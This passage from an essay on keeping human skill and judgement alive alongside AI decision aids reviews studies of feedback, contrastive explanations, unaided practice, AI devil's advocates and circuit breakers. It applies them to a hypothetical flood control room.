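However, there was little harm to prevent. People who had only the assistant did three percentage points worse than people who had none, a difference that was not significant. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for a complete answer may have protected them. By contrast, in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment, 61% of participants said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. If that explanation is right, a system that starts with guidance might protect people more easily than any feedback.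 But the 2026 experiment did not test an assistant that gave complete answers unasked, so the explanation rests only on a comparison between studies.

The feedback also didn't help people judge their own ability. They predicted their test scores no more accurately, and their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were right. The feedback may therefore have acted as a reminder, which people can get used to. The test came immediately after the practice, so it couldn't show whether the effect would last.

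An officer in the control room might get a note saying that she had accepted the heading nine nights in a row without opening a raw message. The system could generate the note from its own logs, and she could read it in seconds. Unlike the people doing fractions, she would often have no correct solution to compare with her own.

### Explanations that answer a likely mistake

People usually learn little from an explanation that lists the reasons for a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues think one cause is that the explanation doesn't address what the person would have done. They built a system that gives contrastive explanations of why its choice is better than the one a person would probably have made.

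One fictional client, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. A second model, trained on choices that laypeople made without help, predicts that many people would pick resistance training. The program keeps only the points on which the two exercises differ. A language model then generates the explanation that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does much more for flexibility.

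Participants chose exercises for five clients alone, then for 14 with or without the AI's help, then for five more alone. On the last five, after adjustment for initial performance, people who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had the AI. The eight-point difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

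The advantage over having no AI is less certain. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise for more than half of the clients, but they don't describe a similar rule for the group without AI. That group may therefore have kept more of its weak or careless participants. The comparison between explanations doesn't have this problem.

People learned more from contrastive explanations but did not get better at rejecting bad advice. They adopted the AI's wrong answers 58% of the time with either type of explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who had its advice chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who worked without it. A measure can therefore improve people's skill while they continue to defer to the system.

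The contrastive explanations also helped participants who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking more than those who scored low. After these explanations, high scorers got 52% of the last choices right, compared with 42% for low scorers. People who are less inclined to consider alternatives may therefore benefit less from being shown one.

In the control room, such an explanation might read, "Officers usually call this a river flood, but the flooded cellars are forty metres above the river." To produce it, the system would need data on how officers tend to misread floods, and for rare events there may be too few past mistakes to learn from.

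### Scheduled work without the system

Airline pilots practise handling failures in simulators, and some also fly parts of ordinary flights by hand. A control room could give its officers similar practice by replaying a recorded storm every month with the ranking switched off. The cancer specialists' framework includes making plans by hand every month. If Casner's findings about pilots apply to officers, they should spend these sessions working out what is wrong, since that ability seems to fade faster than manual skill.

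No trial has compared groups with different amounts of scheduled practice without AI. The colonoscopy studies provide some indirect evidence, because AI was available for only part of the work. Detection without AI fell in Poland, where doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, but not at the Japanese centre, where half the rooms had no AI. If detection fell in Poland because doctors were less attentive, a day without AI may do little unless people have a reason to concentrate, such as seeing their own results afterwards.

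The equations in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) can be used to estimate how much practice a rule would have to require, though the paper doesn't analyse practice schedules. With the settings used for Nora and Tom, skill and delegation balance when people hand over a third of their tasks. If a supervisor caps delegation at 30%, every recruit eventually becomes better than the system and from then on chooses to delegate less. The supervisor could then drop the rule.

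A 90% ceiling on use of the system, which leaves one shift in ten without it, is far too weak, because a dependent officer would settle at a skill of about 0.05. With a system of skill 0.8, the ceiling would have to be below 11%, so officers would do almost everything themselves. These figures depend heavily on how fast people forget. If skill faded twenty times more slowly, one shift in ten would be enough to overtake the weaker system. The equations also treat all practice as equal, but an hour on a difficult storm with a good trainer may teach an officer more than an ordinary night.

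### Making delegation less attractive

Huang and Vishnoi consider three other measures, which change how people respond to the system. They studied all of them with equations and tested none on people.

"Conservative" updating makes people react more strongly when they outperform the system than when it outperforms them. If they react twice as strongly, an officer with skill 0.7 can start by delegating up to about 63% of her tasks, rather than 53%, and still recover. But this doesn't help Tom, because he never outperforms the system. The limit is the same as before for anyone less skilled than the system.

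Simply adjusting more slowly would not be enough for Tom either, and it would put people who are already better than the system at greater risk. If recruits adjusted at half the speed, the boundary at Tom's starting skill of 0.4 would rise from about 24% to 27%, still below the 30% where he starts.

It would help Tom more if delegating felt like a loss, perhaps because the summary opened after a short delay or his manager gave credit for unaided work. The system's penalty in his case is 0.25 per task. If handing over a task also feels like a loss of 0.11, the total is 0.36, the same as his own starting penalty. He then has no reason to delegate more, so his skill keeps rising and he escapes de-skilling. The boundary at skill 0.4 moves up to 43%.

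The points in Maier and colleagues' experiment come closest to a test of this idea. The points reduced overall use of the assistant but did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test results. This is some evidence against the idea, although people may respond more to a manager's opinion over a year than to worthless points over ten fraction problems.

The remaining measure is to penalize people caught using AI. With Tom's system, checks would have to catch about 44% of delegated tasks for the penalty to have the same effect as the perceived cost. A teacher might do this with homework, but it makes little sense in a control room, where the employer installed the system and officers who expected punishment might hide how much they used it.

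### Practising moral judgement

Getting better at fractions won't help anyone choose between the care home and the family in the bungalow. Socratic advisers would have people reason about such choices with a machine. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes exercises in which people reason with each other instead, using a method inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions.

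Participants consider a particular AI application, and each privately writes down their worries and one recommendation. They then sit in a circle and read their recommendations aloud without comment, while the others write down what they hear. Each person picks someone else's recommendation that seems important. In the full version, small groups also look for points that several people made and points that only one person made, then agree on a short list.

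Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots of the exercise in 2024. Thirteen employees of an Italian digital services company spent half a day on a virtual assistant their company was developing. Twenty people at a research workshop and 15 students each spent 90 minutes on an AI tutor. The company later used the recommendations in its work on the assistant. Its employees, the only group to fill in a questionnaire, rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 on average for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection.

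These pilots showed that people will do the exercise and find it worthwhile. They had no comparison group, and nobody tested participants' judgement before and after. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on people is hard to measure, and they believe that moral skill comes from regular practice, which a single session can't provide. The exercise as they ran it would suit the people who decide how many points a care home receives. For the officers, a trainer could replace the AI application with the hardest choice of the previous month.

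The exercise might also preserve a variety of views, because people write before they hear anyone else. But one student said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, while the group concentrated on shared concerns such as data privacy. The two shorter pilots left out the stage at which groups look for isolated opinions, and some workshop participants feared that marginal voices would disappear. At the company, some employees thought reading in turn made everyone equal, while others were uneasy about mixing ranks in one circle.

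### Several interpretations on the screen

A system could show three possible causes, with the messages that support each, instead of one heading. Using three different models to produce them may add less variety than it seems to, since Zöller and colleagues found that models tend to give the same wrong answers. It might work better to give one model three different starting points, for example by asking it what could explain the messages if the river had nothing to do with them.

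Seeing two options doesn't guarantee that people will weigh them. The contrastive explanations always showed an alternative to the AI's choice, yet people accepted wrong suggestions as often as they did with ordinary explanations. Switching to the alternative wouldn't have helped either, because it was also wrong whenever the AI was.

A ranking could also include some messages at random. Of the 4,000 messages in the control room, 3,960 are not on the list, and 30 of those come from the hill. If the system adds the same five random messages to every screen every ten minutes, the chance that at least one from the hill appears within three hours is about 50%. If each of the six officers gets a different five, the chance is about 98%. Each officer reads 90 extra messages in either case, so the improvement comes entirely from showing them different messages. The measure still depends on somebody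 recognising that a wet cellar on a hill is strange.

Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) studied an artificial devil's advocate, a language model that argues against a view so that a group making a decision has to defend that view. A machine has no career to protect, and a junior officer may find it easier to support an objection than to raise one. But nobody in the group believes the machine's argument at first, so the group's effective number of interpretations rises only if someone comes to think the objection might be right.

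The advocate's effect could depend a good deal on which view it challenges. If one officer suspects a burst main and the other five blame the river, an advocate that challenges the majority supports her, but one that challenges her for disagreeing would do harm. A fair test would include groups that are right at the start and count how often they switch to a wrong answer after hearing the advocate. This matters because people in Landes and colleagues' laptop study changed their answers without learning anything new.

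### Random moves and mediators

Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2017) studied people trying to coordinate in networks that included bots, some of which behaved partly at random. This randomness might help because a group can get stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve alone, even though a better one exists. An unexpected move disturbs the arrangement and gives people a chance to find the better one.

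The equivalent in the control room would be to occasionally send a crew to a low-ranked location. This would give the officers evidence that they hadn't selected using their current interpretation. But they couldn't conclude much from a crew finding one dry street on the hill, whereas members of a network can often see when they have solved a coordination problem. A pointless trip is also much worse than an irrelevant message, which takes a few seconds to read, because the crew can't rescue anyone elsewhere in the meantime.

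Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) studied AI-mediated deliberation, in which a system reads what group members think and drafts statements they might all endorse. A mediator that seeks agreement may itself reduce the variety of interpretations. For example, the ten analysts who had 3.3 effective interpretations of the storm could all endorse the sentence "Water from one or more sources has flooded several streets." If we counted interpretations by the statement they signed, we would find only one, although none of the analysts has changed her mind and the crews still don't know where to go. If the analysts later rely on the statement and forget the explanations behind it, the group will actually lose those interpretations.

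The mediator could instead write the strongest version of each explanation that still has a supporter, and add the observation that would best tell them apart. In the storm, that observation might be whether the water in the cellars is muddy or clean. Looking for common ground seems better suited to questions where the group needs a rule everyone can accept, such as whether care homes should take priority. The mediator would still have to record who disagreed, so that the service could return to the question if the rule worked badly.

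### Stepping down, checking for drift and stopping

A group with plenty of skill and variety may still keep a failing interpretation. Comes proposes three measures against this but reports no trials of them.

Comes borrows the term "graceful degradation" for a system that steps down from a high level of automation in a planned way. It slows down, shows where its information came from, invites people to disagree and, if necessary, returns the decision to them. In the control room, the system might first refresh the list less often and show that 80% of the evidence for a river flood came from crews it had sent to the river. It might then display the messages that fit the heading worst and ask each officer for another explanation. Finally, it would remove the heading.

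The hard part is knowing when the system should step down. A trigger based on the system's own uncertainty would not fire in the storm, because the photographs of the embankment make the system more and more certain of "river flood". Counting messages that don't fit would not help much either, since only 30 in 4,000 come from the hill. A better trigger might be 30 flooded cellars in one small area within an hour, a falling river gauge, or any officer pressing a button. Each of these would need testing on past storms to see how often it stopped the system unnecessarily.

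Graceful degradation also faces Bainbridge's problem that people may be too out of practice to take over. If the officers can no longer interpret raw messages, they are worse off with no heading than with a doubtful one. They would therefore need regular practice before a control room could safely use this measure.

Comes uses "temporal reflexivity" to mean the ability to notice that a system has drifted from its original purpose and to intervene in time. A yearly review would be one way to do this. Perhaps the service bought the ranking to reach people in danger sooner, but after three years managers judge it by how quickly officers clear the list. A reviewer could take a hundred messages that ranked below 600th and find out what happened to the people who sent them. She would need access to the raw records and should have no stake in the answer. A right of access also has to be used, and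 the Post Office left its right to see Fujitsu's records unused for years.

A review can identify drift, but somebody has to judge openly whether the drift is bad. Comes also argues that people's values and aims properly change as they understand a situation better. A service that bought its system for floods and now uses it mainly to find isolated old people in heatwaves has left its original purpose, perhaps for a better one. The people on the hill may see that change differently from the managers.

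The third proposal is a circuit breaker, which stops automated systems when their actions begin to set each other off. Stock exchanges use something similar when they halt trading after a steep fall in prices. In a control room, one program might name the cause of an incident, another send crews and a third close roads near the river. Drivers stuck at the closed roads would then send more messages from the river, and the first program would count these as evidence for the cause it had named. A breaker could stop automatic dispatch after ten crews had gone out without any new report from a source the system hadn't influenced. This wouldn't identify the real cause, a burst water main, but it would stop the programs from producing more evidence for the wrong one.

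### What the measures cost

All these measures take time, which is short in an emergency. If deciding first adds two minutes to each of forty decisions, the officers lose 80 minutes. They could reserve the extra step for unusual or serious cases, but the burst main didn't look unusual or serious. It may be safer to do most of the practice during quiet shifts and use only quick measures during storms, such as showing different lists on different screens.

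People also make less accurate decisions when they work without a good system. In the exercise experiment, people with the AI chose correctly 56% of the time while they had it, compared with 31% for people without. If those with the AI had worked alone on one case in ten, their overall rate would have dropped to about 53.5%. That loss may be acceptable if it preserves a skill, but it would fall on the clients in those cases. Practising on recorded cases avoids this, but it takes staff time and may lack some seriousness, as Vallor thought war games did.

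People's dislike of friction is a poor guide to its value. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much participants learned and how competent they felt, and people who followed more of the AI's bad advice enjoyed the task slightly more. An employer who chose a design by surveying staff could easily pick the one that taught them least. But a measure that people hate may not last. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. They also cite a study in which students could get around the restrictions. A guided tutor like the one Bastani and colleagues tested can therefore lose its benefit if students can easily switch to an unrestricted one.

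Measures that encourage disagreement can also keep it going for too long. Once a crew has found the broken pipe, an artificial advocate that still argues for blocked drains wastes everyone's time, and officers who have heard many pointless objections may ignore later ones. One remedy would be to ask any person or machine that defends an interpretation to name in advance an observation that would count against it. For example, the officer who suspected the drains would drop the idea when a crew found them clear, and those who blamed the river would have written down at midnight that a falling gauge should make them reconsider.
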